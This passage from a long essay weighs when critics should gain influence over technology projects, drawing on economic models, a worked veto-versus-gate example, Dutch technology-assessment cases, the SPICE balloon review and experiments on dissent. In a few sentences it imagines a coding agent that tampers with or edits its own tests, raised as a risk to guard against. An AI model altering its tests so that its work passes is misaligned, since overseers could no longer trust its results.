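Acemoglu and Lensman favour slow adoption because in their model information arrives with time, and adoption only increases the number of sectors that may get stuck. In Gans's model, delay postpones both the information and the benefits, and if adoption is reversible, there is little reason not to go faster.

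For AI, the right assumption depends on the harm. Testers can find out in a sealed environment whether a model helps with a cyberattack. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans explains that laboratory tests can reveal a product's direct effects but not what happens once people change their behaviour in response. An objector who asks for a delay to study these indirect effects may learn very little from it.

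In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. Internal use and limited release can both serve as such experiments, but they are safe only if small-scale use does small-scale harm, as it does in Gans's model. That assumption is reasonable for a poor tutoring program, but not for a model that could help one customer attack a power grid.

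Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning that comes both from the passage of time and from using the technology. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, and revise the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what else the firm has learned or how heavily the firm discounts harm to others. A firm that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does so because it sees a benefit in caution, and society shares that benefit.

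In a lab, this would resemble a series of gates, each limiting the size of the next step. Koh and Sanguanmoo give less support to calls for a complete halt. They judge that a 2023 open letter asking for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, partly because people have since learned a great deal from continued scaling.

### Veto, voice and gate in numbers

All these models have a planner or regulator who sets the pace, but none includes a colleague who raises an objection that may be mistaken. The simple calculation below includes one. Its numbers are invented and are meant only to show how accuracy and cost interact.

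A project is worth V = 100. With probability p = 0.2 it has a flaw that will do harm H = 200. A review catches a share s of the flaws and raises false alarms on a share f of the sound projects. Each alarm, right or wrong, costs c, and a correct alarm prevents the harm. The expected value is

V − p(1 − s)H − [ps + (1 − p)f]c

The second term is the harm from flaws that reviewers miss, and the third is the cost of all alarms.

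Early reviewers see only a plan, so they catch 40% of flaws and raise false alarms on 30% of sound projects. If they have voice, an alarm leads to a redesign on paper and costs 5. If they have a veto, an alarm cancels the project and costs the full 100. Late reviewers can test a finished model. They catch 90% of flaws and raise false alarms on 5% of sound projects, but a repair at that stage costs 40.

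| Arrangement | Harm from missed flaws | Cost of alarms | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Early veto | 24 | 32 | 44 |
| Early voice | 24 | 1.6 | 74.4 |
| Late gate | 4 | 8.8 | 87.2 |
| Early voice and late gate | 2.4 | 7.7 | 89.9 |
| Late gate, repair impossible (c = 100) | 4 | 22 | 74 |
| Early voice and late gate, repair impossible | 2.4 | 16.8 | 80.8 |

The early veto is worse than no review. Out of 100 projects, 20 have a flaw and 80 are sound. Early reviewers raise 32 alarms, of which 8 are correct and 24 are false. Cancelling a flawed project gains the company 100, because it avoids harm of 200 but gives up a project worth 100. Cancelling a sound project loses 100. The early veto therefore gains 800 and loses 2,400, for a net loss of 1,600.

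Early voice does much better than no review, even with the same poor judgement, because a false alarm now means a loss of 5. The objectors don't need to be right very often if acting on their advice loses little.

An early veto can still be better than no review under other conditions. If a quarter of alarms are correct, the harm must exceed 400, four times the value of the project. If the harm is 200, false alarms must affect fewer than 10% of sound projects. A lawyer checking a licence may well be that accurate, but a safety researcher judging an untrained model probably isn't. Even when a veto is better than no review, voice is better still if the builders listen and a cheap redesign removes the flaw.

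The late gate does well because its reviewers are accurate. They raise 22 alarms per 100 projects, and 18 of those alarms are correct. Adding early voice to the gate raises the expected value by only 2.7, because the gate would have caught most of the flaws found early anyway.

If late repair is impossible, every alarm at the gate leads to a cancelled project, and early voice adds 6.8. Early voice alone then scores 74.4, slightly better than the 74 for the late gate alone. Early voice is worth more when a design is more entrenched by the time it reaches the gate. How much late repair costs in practice has to be measured.

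The formula leaves out harm done before the late gate, such as theft during training. If a quarter of a flaw's harm happens before the gate, the value of the late gate falls from 87.2 to 78.2. Above about 36%, early voice alone is better.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) finds a similar problem in a model of a lab that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. The lab has a reason to postpone a pause because safety research may become more productive later, but a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. In one scenario, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while still using spare capacity for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,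 and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the comparison matters more than the exact percentages.

**Builders may also ignore early objections.** If they act on a random half of them, early voice has an expected value of 67.2. If they act on none, the value is 60, the same as with no review. In practice, builders are likely to reject the objections that would burden them most, which may include the most important ones. Combining voice with a gate is safer because builders who ignore every early objection still face the gate. The expected value then falls only to 87.2, provided that whoever decides at the gate acts on what the reviewers find.

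Finally, **objectors learn by being present**. Someone who has attended meetings since the start may know which shortcuts the builders took and what to test. If that knowledge raises the share of remaining flaws caught at the gate from 90% to 95%, the combination is worth 90.9 instead of 89.9. But reviewers who helped shape a design may share its builders' blind spots. The combination is still better than a late gate with fresh reviewers if the familiar reviewers catch at least 76% of the remaining flaws. A company can reduce this risk by using different people for the early and late reviews, but it then loses some of what the early objectors learned.

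## Historical cases of outsiders brought into technology design

Early objections do little good unless builders act on them. Since the 1980s, researchers and government agencies have tried to make this more likely by involving users, critics and other outsiders in the design of new technologies. They call this constructive technology assessment (CTA), and several have described in detail who took part, when, and what the designers then changed.

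### From forecasting effects to changing designs

CTA grew out of disappointment with forecasting. In the 1950s, think tanks such as RAND forecast technological trends to help large companies and government agencies decide where to invest. Analysts later tried to forecast harmful side effects as well, and in 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it. Confidence in such forecasts then fell, as van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues (1998) recount in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*. The 1973 oil crisis made many assessments worthless, including some that few people had thought were about energy. One analyst predicted that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibres in car tyres, but it never caught on. Suppliers introduced the telephone for business, but customers used it to chat.

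Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, objects that assessors usually studied options that engineers had already designed, and reported to policymakers rather than to the engineers. This objection would hold even if the assessors' forecasts were accurate. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Schot traces the problem to a division of labour in which designers work in laboratories where they don't have to think about social effects, and regulators set limits on the product afterwards. Yet designers always make assumptions about who will use a product, under what rules and with what infrastructure. Advocates of constructive technology assessment want designers to state these assumptions early, compare them with those of the people who will live with the result, and keep doing so as the design changes.

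*The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) traces the approach, known as CTA, mainly to the Netherlands and Denmark. In 1984 the Dutch government called for technology assessment that would contribute to decisions while people were still making them. Two years later it set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which paid for much of the early work on CTA. After a critical evaluation in 1992, NOTA became the Rathenau Institute and turned mainly to informing Parliament and organising public debates.

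One of these debates, in 1993, was about genetically modified animals and followed the Danish consensus conference model. For three days, 15 lay people questioned experts they had chosen, and then issued a closing statement. No design team had to respond to it, so the conference was public participation but not CTA. Residents of Groningen came closer to CTA in 1995, when they held four workshops and worked out several feasible traffic systems for their congested city. But the traffic engineers did not attend, which Schot thinks defeated the purpose.

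Schot and Rip identify three strategies for CTA. In technology forcing, a government or another powerful body demands a result that existing products cannot deliver, such as a much lower emission limit, and leaves developers to work out how to achieve it. Schot counts this as CTA because a well-designed demand can make developers, users and regulators respond to one another even if they never meet. In strategic niche management, someone shelters a new technology from the market for a time, for example by subsidising electric buses in one town, so that developers and passengers can learn from the trial before anyone invests on a large scale. The third strategy is to create "loci for alignment", such as standing forums or shared test sites, where the people promoting a technology regularly deal with the people it affects.

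None of these strategies requires predicting every harm. A niche trial is close to Collingridge's advice to make mistakes small and easy to correct. A forum gives objectors a way to raise concerns. Technology forcing can bar a product from sale until it meets the standard.

### Recyclable cars and cleaner factories

NOTA's early projects brought together people who already influenced a product but did not talk to each other. Around 1990, a study of car recycling found that designers were using new materials to make cars lighter, safer and rust-proof. These made it harder for recyclers to recover parts and materials. According to van den Ende and colleagues, putting the two groups in contact and adapting the design process contributed to a solution, though they name no part that the designers changed.

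NOTA's larger PRISMA project encouraged companies to prevent waste instead of filtering it out at the end of the pipe. It connected companies with government agencies and connected departments within companies. The companies kept full control over their designs. Schot reports that some began to consider the environment during design and to measure their impact continuously, and that the ministries responsible for clean technology shifted their emphasis from filters to prevention.

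But the companies mostly adopted small, easy measures. More radical designs would have required talks with environmental groups and users, which never took place. The participants in PRISMA could point out waste that a company was glad to avoid, but they were not the people most likely to say that it was making the wrong product.

### Substitutes for meat

A better-documented project, which did include outsiders, aimed to develop "novel protein foods" to replace meat. It was the exception in a programme the Dutch government started in 1993 to develop technologies that would use resources at least ten times more efficiently within 50 years. Most of the programme's projects involved only technology developers, partly because the managers needed concrete proposals to attract companies, which were the only source of lasting funds.

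*Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) follows this project from the first idea to its effects ten years later. Quist had worked for the programme on meat alternatives since 1994, and so knew the project well but was not an independent judge of it.

In 1992, the programme's founders suggested growing meat outside the animal. Staff then discussed the idea with scientists, Unilever and Gist-brocades, and a consultancy studied its feasibility and identified 15 categories of possible foods. Consumer and environmental groups took no part until December 1994, when they met researchers, officials, food companies and a supermarket chain at the first of three workshops. By then the programme had decided to address the environmental burden of meat by developing new foods that had a twentieth of the burden of pork and appealed to both consumers and producers.

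The groups could comment on interim results and record their disagreements in a final statement, but had no say over the budget or whether the project continued. A steering committee approved the second half of the research in June 1995. The companies that paid for part of the project had seats on its advisory board and could speak to the project manager privately.

Meanwhile, researchers dropped laboratory-grown tissue because it needed too much energy and the technology was immature. They defined 18 options based on plants and microorganisms and selected seven for closer study. They concluded that these would burden the environment 10 to 30 times less than pork.

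Accounts of the workshops' influence differ. Schot credits them with redirecting research towards taste and texture, which the developers had neglected. Quist rates the participants' influence as fairly low and, drawing on an evaluation by Anne Loeber, says that the project team made limited use of their comments because it cared more about winning their commitment. Both accounts may be correct, because food companies had good reason to act on a warning that their product would taste bad. Schot adds that participants never discussed what people value in food, so although they could help improve a meat substitute, they did not debate whether a substitute was the right goal.

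The idea survived. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) list a university research programme (Profetas) and new protein foods from several companies among the results after ten years. It is hard to tell how much the consumer and environmental groups contributed to these results, because the companies and scientists had been involved from the beginning.

### A new harbour for Rotterdam

In Rotterdam, the public could discuss the goal of a project, whereas the consumer groups arrived after the goal had been set. The Dutch cabinet had been criticized for forcing through an unpopular freight railway, so in April 1996 it set aside a year for a debate on whether the port of Rotterdam needed more land, before officials drafted a plan. Residents and interest groups took part in public discussions, workshops, interviews and round tables.

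Estimates of how much more land the port needed ranged from zero to 2,000 hectares. VERM, the organisation running the debate, reported general agreement that the port would be about 1,000 hectares short by 2018. Non-governmental organisations disagreed, arguing that the port's companies used their land inefficiently because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted sites. The final decision was to build the new harbour.

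In a survey, 71% of participants said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. Many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out of the open discussions and commented only afterwards, so the people with the most power never had to answer the objections in front of those who had raised them.

The debate did affect the details. VERM's final report included proposals from the public sessions, such as ferries, passenger trains on the freight line and underground pipelines for goods. The cabinet's decision also called for studies of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour. Schot, who regards the debate as CTA even though it wasn't called that, says that this would never have happened without the debate. That is plausible for the ideas VERM took from particular sessions. But the usual planning procedure also includes public hearings, where objectors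 might have won some of the same studies.

### Workshops on laboratories the size of a chip

CTA practitioners were able to begin work on nanotechnology before there was much of a product to discuss. One example is the lab-on-a-chip, a very small device that performs laboratory analyses, such as testing a drop of blood at a patient's bedside. In the mid-2000s, Dutch researchers had working prototypes, but no design had become entrenched. *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* describes the aim of intervening at this point as bypassing the Collingridge dilemma.

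van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, used a procedure with three steps. Participants received information about the field. Each then worked out a scenario for its future in an interview. Finally they met in workshops to discuss the issues. The workshops came in four versions, which differed in how they used the scenarios and in the mix of participants, and van Merkerk interviewed people again two months later.

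The evaluation looked mainly at whether participants had gained knowledge and used it. Some better understood where they stood in relation to others, and some changed their positions. However, van Merkerk also had to explain why they had taken only limited action. Two months is a short time to change a research plan. The workshops may also have come too early to change much, since even a persuasive critic has no decision to influence when nobody is about to choose between designs.

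Researchers also had their own purposes in such meetings. The thesis *Anticipatory interventions and the co-evolution of nanotechnology* treats such workshops as "windows on the world" that let researchers observe how people prepare for a new technology. A workshop can succeed as research even if no developer changes anything.

### The stage gate for the SPICE balloon

None of the outsiders in these Dutch projects could delay the work, but a British panel could in 2011, when it reviewed an outdoor test planned by the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project. SPICE studied whether people could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanoes do. Three public research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), paid its £1.6 million cost.

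SPICE began in March 2010 at a "sandpit", a five-day event where researchers who may be strangers form teams and compete for funding. *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) draws on interviews with people involved in the project and its review. The sandpit's organisers had invited Duncan McLaren, the head of Friends of the Earth Scotland, to be provocative, and he raised the ethics of the research. But they had selected only two social scientists, one of whom said it was unclear what the funders wanted them to do. A senior academic recalled that the ethical discussion got lost and returned "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded".

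The project included a small outdoor test. The team would float a balloon one kilometre above a field in Norfolk, pump 150 litres of water up a hose and spray it into the air. They wanted to see how the balloon and its tether moved so they could improve their computer models of a system 20 times larger.

After the sandpit, EPSRC added a public dialogue and made the test subject to a stage gate, a type of review that companies use to decide whether a product may go on to the next phase. Richard Owen, an environmental scientist who worked on research policy, developed five criteria. The team had to show that:

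1. it had identified the risks of the test and could keep them acceptable;
2. the test complied with the relevant regulations;
3. it would communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. it had described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to keep them under review;
5. it had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

The first two concern the balloon, and the other three mostly concern the technology it might lead to, which an ordinary safety review would not cover.

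#### "Pass pending"

The panel met on 15 June 2011. The sociologist Phil Macnaghten chaired it, and the other members were an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer, McLaren and a second sociologist, Brian Wynne. They interviewed the team and decided on "pass pending". They judged that the team had met the first two criteria but had more to do on the other three.

People understood this verdict differently. One panel member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel had probably agreed that failing any one criterion meant failing overall. This created some pressure to choose "pass pending" instead of "fail". This member took the verdict to mean that the team would pass only if it did further work and the panel found that work adequate. Matt Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, wrote the next day that the team had passed, pending some further effort. Another panel member wondered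 why the panel was reviewing a balloon at all, since the test could not show whether climate engineering was feasible, let alone acceptable.

On 14 September, two of the universities and one of the funders announced that the test would probably take place within months, and cited the stage gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly. By then the *Guardian* had reported concerns about the experiment, and on 26 September an international coalition of campaign groups wrote to the British energy secretary. More than fifty organisations signed a petition, partly because they feared that research alone would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. Officials postponed the test for at least six months. In November Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* that the panel would reconvene to assess a revised response, but it never did.

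#### Several reasons for one cancellation

Watson announced the cancellation on 16 May 2012, though Murphy and colleagues date it to October, when EPSRC published an update. *Testbed news* (2012), a post on Watson's blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, gives three reasons, including the lack of international rules for such research and Watson's personal view that even a harmless demonstration was somewhat premature. Many in the team disagreed with that view.

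There was also a patent application for the delivery technology. Most of the team learned its details only a year into the project. The applicants were Hugh Hunt, the engineer in charge of the balloon, and Peter Davidson, an adviser at the sandpit. In a news report published alongside Nature's *A charter for geoengineering* (2012), Watson called the possible conflict of interest a decisive factor. Hunt and Davidson said they had been open about the application before SPICE won its funding. Hunt did not expect to earn money from it and said patents were normal in engineering.

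Watson's last reason was that resolving these issues would take too long for the results to help the modellers, so postponing the test amounted to cancelling it.

Hunt put more weight on the review. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, Hunt said that EPSRC had taken "a very long time" to give permission and that the team was tired of waiting. Durham University went further. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case the university submitted to a national assessment that rewards research with practical impact, says that the test was withdrawn as a result of applying Owen and Macnaghten's framework. The university had an interest in saying so. The review did delay the test, and without it the team might have flown the balloon in autumn 2011. But none of the five criteria covered who owned the technology, and the protests would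 probably have happened anyway.

#### Was it a false alarm?

There was hardly any alarm about the danger of the test itself that could have proved false. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, and few people could have feared 150 litres of water. The objectors feared the technology that the test might encourage, and cancelling the test could not show whether they were right.

The gate came late for their objection. The time to ask whether public money should pay for work on delivery systems was the sandpit in March 2010. McLaren raised the ethics there, but nobody had to respond before the funding was awarded. By June 2011 the team had a grant, a design and a schedule, and the panel had to decide whether a balloon could fly and discuss the future of climate engineering at the same time.

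The gate also had no firm date for a second decision. For a project with a fixed end date, an open-ended delay has the same effect as a veto, but nobody has to take responsibility for it or give reasons. "Pass pending" would have been a much better verdict with a list of the missing work and a date for the panel's yes-or-no decision.

Cancelling the experiment did limited damage to the research. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's study of geoengineering, was sorry to see it go but called it an optional extra to more important work. The modelling continued, and Hunt's group flew kites instead to study how wind affects a line. In 2013 EPSRC adopted a policy that asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Murphy and colleagues point out that few of the scientists who had to follow the policy had helped to write it. The current version, UKRI's *Framework for responsible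 innovation*, commits the council to broadening debate "at an early stage".

### Invited critics and the people who pay

A common criticism of CTA is that the outsiders have little power, and the Dutch cases support it. Schot can reply that members of the consumer and environmental groups in the protein project felt better equipped to deal with biotechnology afterwards. But that benefits the public only if they get another chance to use what they learned, with people who have to listen to them.

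Schot also hopes that supporters and opponents who design a technology together will share responsibility for its effects. This disadvantages critics who cannot change the main decisions. The social scientists who ran the public dialogue for SPICE recognized this danger and kept their distance from the project because they feared that environmental groups would otherwise doubt their independence.

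Genus and Coles made the related criticism in 2005 that firms take part in CTA on their own terms. The protein project's funders had private access to its manager, and Rotterdam's industry representatives chose when to speak. Defenders usually reply that firms control the designs, so a forum they refuse to join will end up like the traffic workshops in Groningen. Organisers therefore have a reason to avoid the questions that firms like least.

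SPICE suggests that funders can also get builders to take part. The team attended the review because its funder, EPSRC, required it to. As Hunt said, "It's their money". A regulator or chief executive can also attach such a condition to a project. Campaign groups and junior staff can't, so they need someone who controls the budget to insist that builders answer them.

### Missing measurements

Few people have checked whether CTA leads to better products. Schot's criteria concern the process, namely whether participants look ahead, treat technical and social choices as one problem, and learn. In 2001 Schot wrote that CTA embraces wider participation as an end in itself. The later encyclopedia entry retracts this, saying that "broader" does not necessarily mean "better". It also predicts that CTA will reduce undesired effects, and concedes that some design processes will slow down. Both effects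 could in principle be measured, but the case reports give no figures for the harm avoided or the cost of the delay.

Ten-year studies like Quist's are rare. Quist found that most earlier evaluations of similar projects had stopped soon after the projects ended, and none had waited more than three years. This is understandable, because some harms take decades to appear and harms that designers prevented can't be counted. But an evaluator could at least record each objection, the builders' response and whether the final product changed.

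Many of the evaluators also had a stake in the results. Schot helped to develop CTA, van Merkerk both designed and assessed the workshops, and Quist had worked on the protein project. Murphy and colleagues studied SPICE partly because everyone who had published critical reflections on its review had been directly involved in it.

Another weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Unilever's food scientists, for example, might have raised the problem of taste in meat substitutes even without consumer groups. Van Merkerk compared four kinds of workshop, which is more than most evaluators did. This can show which kind works better, but not whether a workshop is better than none.

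### Timing and power changed together

These gaps matter a great deal for the question of when to hear objectors, because the cases differ in much more than timing.

| Case | What builders or officials had already settled when outsiders joined | Outsiders' power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam harbour | Little; even the need for new land was open | Voice | Harbour approved; extra transport ideas and studies |
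| Lab-on-a-chip | Prototypes, but no dominant design | Voice | Participants learned; little action after two months |
| Novel protein foods | The goal of replacing meat and the environmental target | Voice | More attention to taste; goal unchanged |
| SPICE balloon | Funding, team and design of the test | Review at a gate | Test delayed, then cancelled |

The people who joined earliest, in Rotterdam, did not change the main decision, while the SPICE panel, which joined latest, helped to end an experiment. But the SPICE panel's approval was a condition of going ahead, and the people of Rotterdam had no comparable power, so these cases don't show that late objections work better. A British panel with the same power in March 2010 might have steered the money towards modelling and avoided the argument about the balloon. It might also have rejected the whole project on little more than a description.

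Case reports are more useful for showing which topics become impossible to discuss, and when. By December 1994, a consumer group could improve the new protein foods but was poorly placed to argue for a different solution. Researchers can also use case reports to trace a proposal from a particular meeting to a final plan, as Schot did for Rotterdam's ferries and pipelines. Such a trace is good evidence that giving outsiders a say can change details. The protein project is evidence that critics can join midway through research without stopping it.

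To measure the effect of timing alone, a funder would have to give the same kind of panel the same powers over a number of similar projects, and randomly assign each project to be reviewed either at the proposal stage or just before the first test. It would then have to follow the projects for years, including those the panels stopped.

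## Experiments and measurements on early criticism and late correction

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on when objectors should gain influence. But researchers have tested several assumptions behind arguments about timing. They have measured whether criticism reduces the number of ideas a group produces, whether a visitor's questions can change work in a laboratory, how much more late repairs cost, and whether drug companies do better after early talks with a regulator. Almost none of this evidence comes from AI projects.

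### Criticism and the supply of ideas

The best-known rule against early criticism comes from Alex Osborn, a partner in a New York advertising agency, who devised brainstorming in the late 1940s. He told groups to aim for quantity, welcome far-fetched ideas and never criticise. As Curhan (2022) recounts in *Improve Creative Brainstorming with Constructive Criticism*, Osborn thought creativity "so delicate a flower that praise tends to make it bloom". If Osborn was right, a lawyer who merely speaks up at the first planning meeting could lead engineers to keep ideas to themselves.

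Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the rule against criticising ideas in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), with 52 groups of students in Berkeley and 39 in Paris. Each group of five, one of whom only took notes, had 20 minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion in their region. Some groups received no further advice. The researchers told the others to say whatever came to mind, but asked some of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas and the rest to debate and even criticise them. Afterwards, the members each wrote down any ideas they had held back or thought of since.

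| Instruction | Ideas per group, US | Ideas per group, France | Total per person, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 15.5 | 5.8 |
| Do not criticise | 23.7 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Debate and criticise | 24.8 | 21.0 | 7.4 |

The last column adds each person's later ideas to a quarter of the group's ideas.

During the sessions, groups told to debate produced clearly more ideas than groups without instructions, but their lead over groups that followed Osborn's rule was small enough to be due to chance. Debate significantly beat Osborn's rule only on total ideas per person, and that test made significance easier to reach by counting four people who shared a group score as four independent observations. The safer conclusion is that permission to criticise did not reduce the number of ideas, which still contradicts Osborn.

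Berkun's *In Defense of Brainstorming* objects that nobody trained the groups to brainstorm or showed them a good session. It adds that the debating groups were arguably brainstorming too, since their instructions were nearly the same. Nemeth and colleagues also counted ideas without judging their quality.

In a later experiment that considered the quality of ideas, Jared Curhan, Tatiana Labuzova and Aditi Mehta ran 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in MIT's disputed plan to build in Kendall Square, near its campus. *Cooperative Criticism* reports that the effect of criticism depended on whether a group only had to list ideas or also had to pick the most promising one.

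Walsh reports in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* that in groups that only listed ideas, encouraging criticism led to 16% more ideas, which outside judges rated 17% more creative. In groups that also had to choose among their ideas, it led to 16% fewer ideas, rated 23% less creative. Curhan and colleagues think that people take criticism as help when they share a goal and as an attack when they compete. In a second experiment, about talks between a union and management, every participant received the same criticism and the pattern was similar, so harsher words among competitors cannot fully explain the difference.

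A veto raises the stakes in the same way as choosing a favourite idea, but much more. Engineers who know that one objection can end their project have reason to defend the plan instead of improving it, and to stop mentioning its weak points. The Kendall Square result suggests inviting objectors while the builders are still collecting options, and choosing between those options at a later meeting.

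### Sincere and assigned dissent

A company cannot count on somebody disagreeing at the right moment, but it can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they privately think. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk found in a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

Using a devil's advocate can take time. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the technique with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. Among 25 groups given a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate arrived at better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

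Sincere dissenters seem to be more useful than people assigned to disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned argument, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the advocates. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of further support for their original view.

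*Productive conflict in group decision making* describes a similar result from a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already favour. A member who truly preferred another option reduced this habit more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

Real disagreement can also help a group find facts that its members hold separately. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. No member alone had enough information to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions than groups that began by agreeing on a weaker candidate.

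A company planning a coding agent should therefore prefer a researcher who really expects the agent to tamper with its tests over an engineer asked to play the sceptic. Lawyers and safety staff usually believe their objections, but colleagues may assume they object because it is their job. That assumption could make them less effective, since even the advocate known to believe the assigned argument was less effective than a sincere dissenter. But specialists know things that students playing a role do not, and these experiments did not test how far that knowledge makes up for the disadvantage.

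The experiments also did not compare criticism at the start of a project with criticism a year later. They weaken the claim that early criticism stifles ideas, but they cannot show that early is the best time for it.

### Questions at the laboratory bench

Erik Fisher's method, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), put a questioner in the laboratory, whereas constructive technology assessment mostly took researchers out of their laboratories to meet critics. STIR responded to a 2003 US law that required nanotechnology programmes to integrate research on social, ethical and environmental concerns with the technical work. Earlier research on the ethics of genetics had run alongside the science and had a reputation for changing nothing.

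Smolka and Fisher (2024) explain the method in *Technology assessment in science and engineering*. A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a research team for about 12 weeks, watches its work and talks regularly with its members. They take one routine decision at a time and go through four headings:

1. **Opportunity:** what is there to decide?
2. **Considerations:** what matters to the decision, including effects outside the laboratory?
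3. **Alternatives:** what else could the researcher do?
4. **Outcomes:** what would follow from each choice?

For the coding agent, the opportunity might be deciding where to store the tests. The engineer might first mention only speed, then add under considerations that the agent could edit the files. A read-only folder would be an alternative, and the outcome would be a slightly slower set-up with tests the agent cannot change. The visitor does not have to forecast anything or argue for a particular answer.

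Fisher calls the resulting changes midstream modulation because they happen after others have set the research agenda and before regulators deal with the product. Social concerns already affect some decisions without anyone noticing, which is de facto modulation. Modulation becomes reflexive when researchers notice this influence, and deliberate when they then change what they say, plan or do.

In Fisher's pilot study, a nanotechnology researcher realized over several conversations that an experimental catalyst raised contamination and disposal problems, and replaced it with a less environmentally harmful one. Biotechnology researchers in industry at first thought social questions were not their responsibility, but came to see them as part of the job. The US National Science Foundation funded 30 coordinated studies, and by 2024 researchers had used the classic form of the method in more than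 80 studies.

The replaced catalyst is good evidence that questions can change a design while work continues. Smolka and Fisher describe examples but give no rate, so it is less clear how often this happens. They also cite work, including a study of construction research, suggesting that the barriers can be insurmountable. The visitors usually documented the effects of their own conversations, so they had an interest in finding some.

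The method may also miss the most uncomfortable objections. In its classic form, the visitor does not promote an agenda, and the subjects that come up depend on what the researchers choose to discuss. A newer version, STIR 2.0, lets the visitor raise other values, but few if any published studies have been designed around it. <br>

Smolka and Fisher report no measurements of speed, so they don't show that such a visitor changes research without slowing it, as supporters would like to say. Somebody could test the claim by pairing similar laboratories, placing a visitor in one laboratory from each pair, and comparing how long their projects took and what they changed. The visitor probably takes up little of the researchers' time directly, since the work is mainly conversation, but researchers who replace a catalyst may also have to repeat earlier work.

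### The price of late repairs

Software engineers have long argued that problems should be raised early because late repairs cost far more. Once the code is written, changing one sentence in the specification can mean rewriting hundreds of lines, along with the tests and the manual. If the same is true of AI, early objectors can be wrong quite often and still save money.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the evidence for the belief that software faults cost more to fix the later they are found. Barry Boehm first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. His 1981 book combined data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. The cost of fixing a fault rose about a hundredfold before delivery in large projects, but much less in small ones.

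Most later authors relied on Boehm's book, directly or through one another. Menzies and colleagues examined a table in a NASA report that listed nine sources as studies of the cost of software errors. Only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and four of the others gave invented examples.

Other measurements vary widely. Toshiba engineers told a workshop that in large projects a fault cost 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, and IBM engineers put the ratio at 117, but the data behind these ratios are not available. At a NASA space centre, some classes of minor fault took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

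Menzies and colleagues tested whether faults take longer to fix the longer they stay in a product. They studied 171 projects that companies carried out between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers logged their working time and recorded when each fault was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed to get an average repair time. In the great majority of comparisons, faults that had stayed in the product through more development phases did not take significantly longer to fix.

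This is strong evidence against a universal law, but the projects were small. Half of them lasted about two months or less, and the typical team had six or seven people. The data stop before delivery, so they exclude faults that customers found. An average can also hide a rare mistake that forces a team to start again.

It also matters that all the teams used the Team Software Process, a method developed and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Menzies and colleagues regard it mainly as a better way to record work, and doubt that it could eliminate such a widespread problem. But the method also makes developers review their own work and inspect one another's at several stages, which may remove the worst faults before they spread.

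A million-line missile defence system gives some support to this explanation. Its repair costs rose only slowly in the later phases, and Boehm credited a development process that dealt early with risks in the overall design. Early criticism of a design can therefore be the reason late repairs are cheap.

Neither Boehm's hundredfold rise nor the flat result applies to everything an AI company builds. The coding agent's permissions and the folder that holds its tests are ordinary software. Engineers can probably change them late with little effort, much as in the 171 projects, as long as no customer depends on them. A bad choice of pretraining data is more like a specification mistake in one of Boehm's large projects, because all later training builds on it. Experiments on the models themselves are a better guide to how hard late correction is than any analogy with software.

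In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, a late repair costs eight times as much as a redesign on paper. If both cost the same, adding early voice to a late gate would raise the expected value by only about 0.3, rather than 2.7. An early objector saves the company little when late repair is cheap and a good test exists.

### Early advice on drug trials

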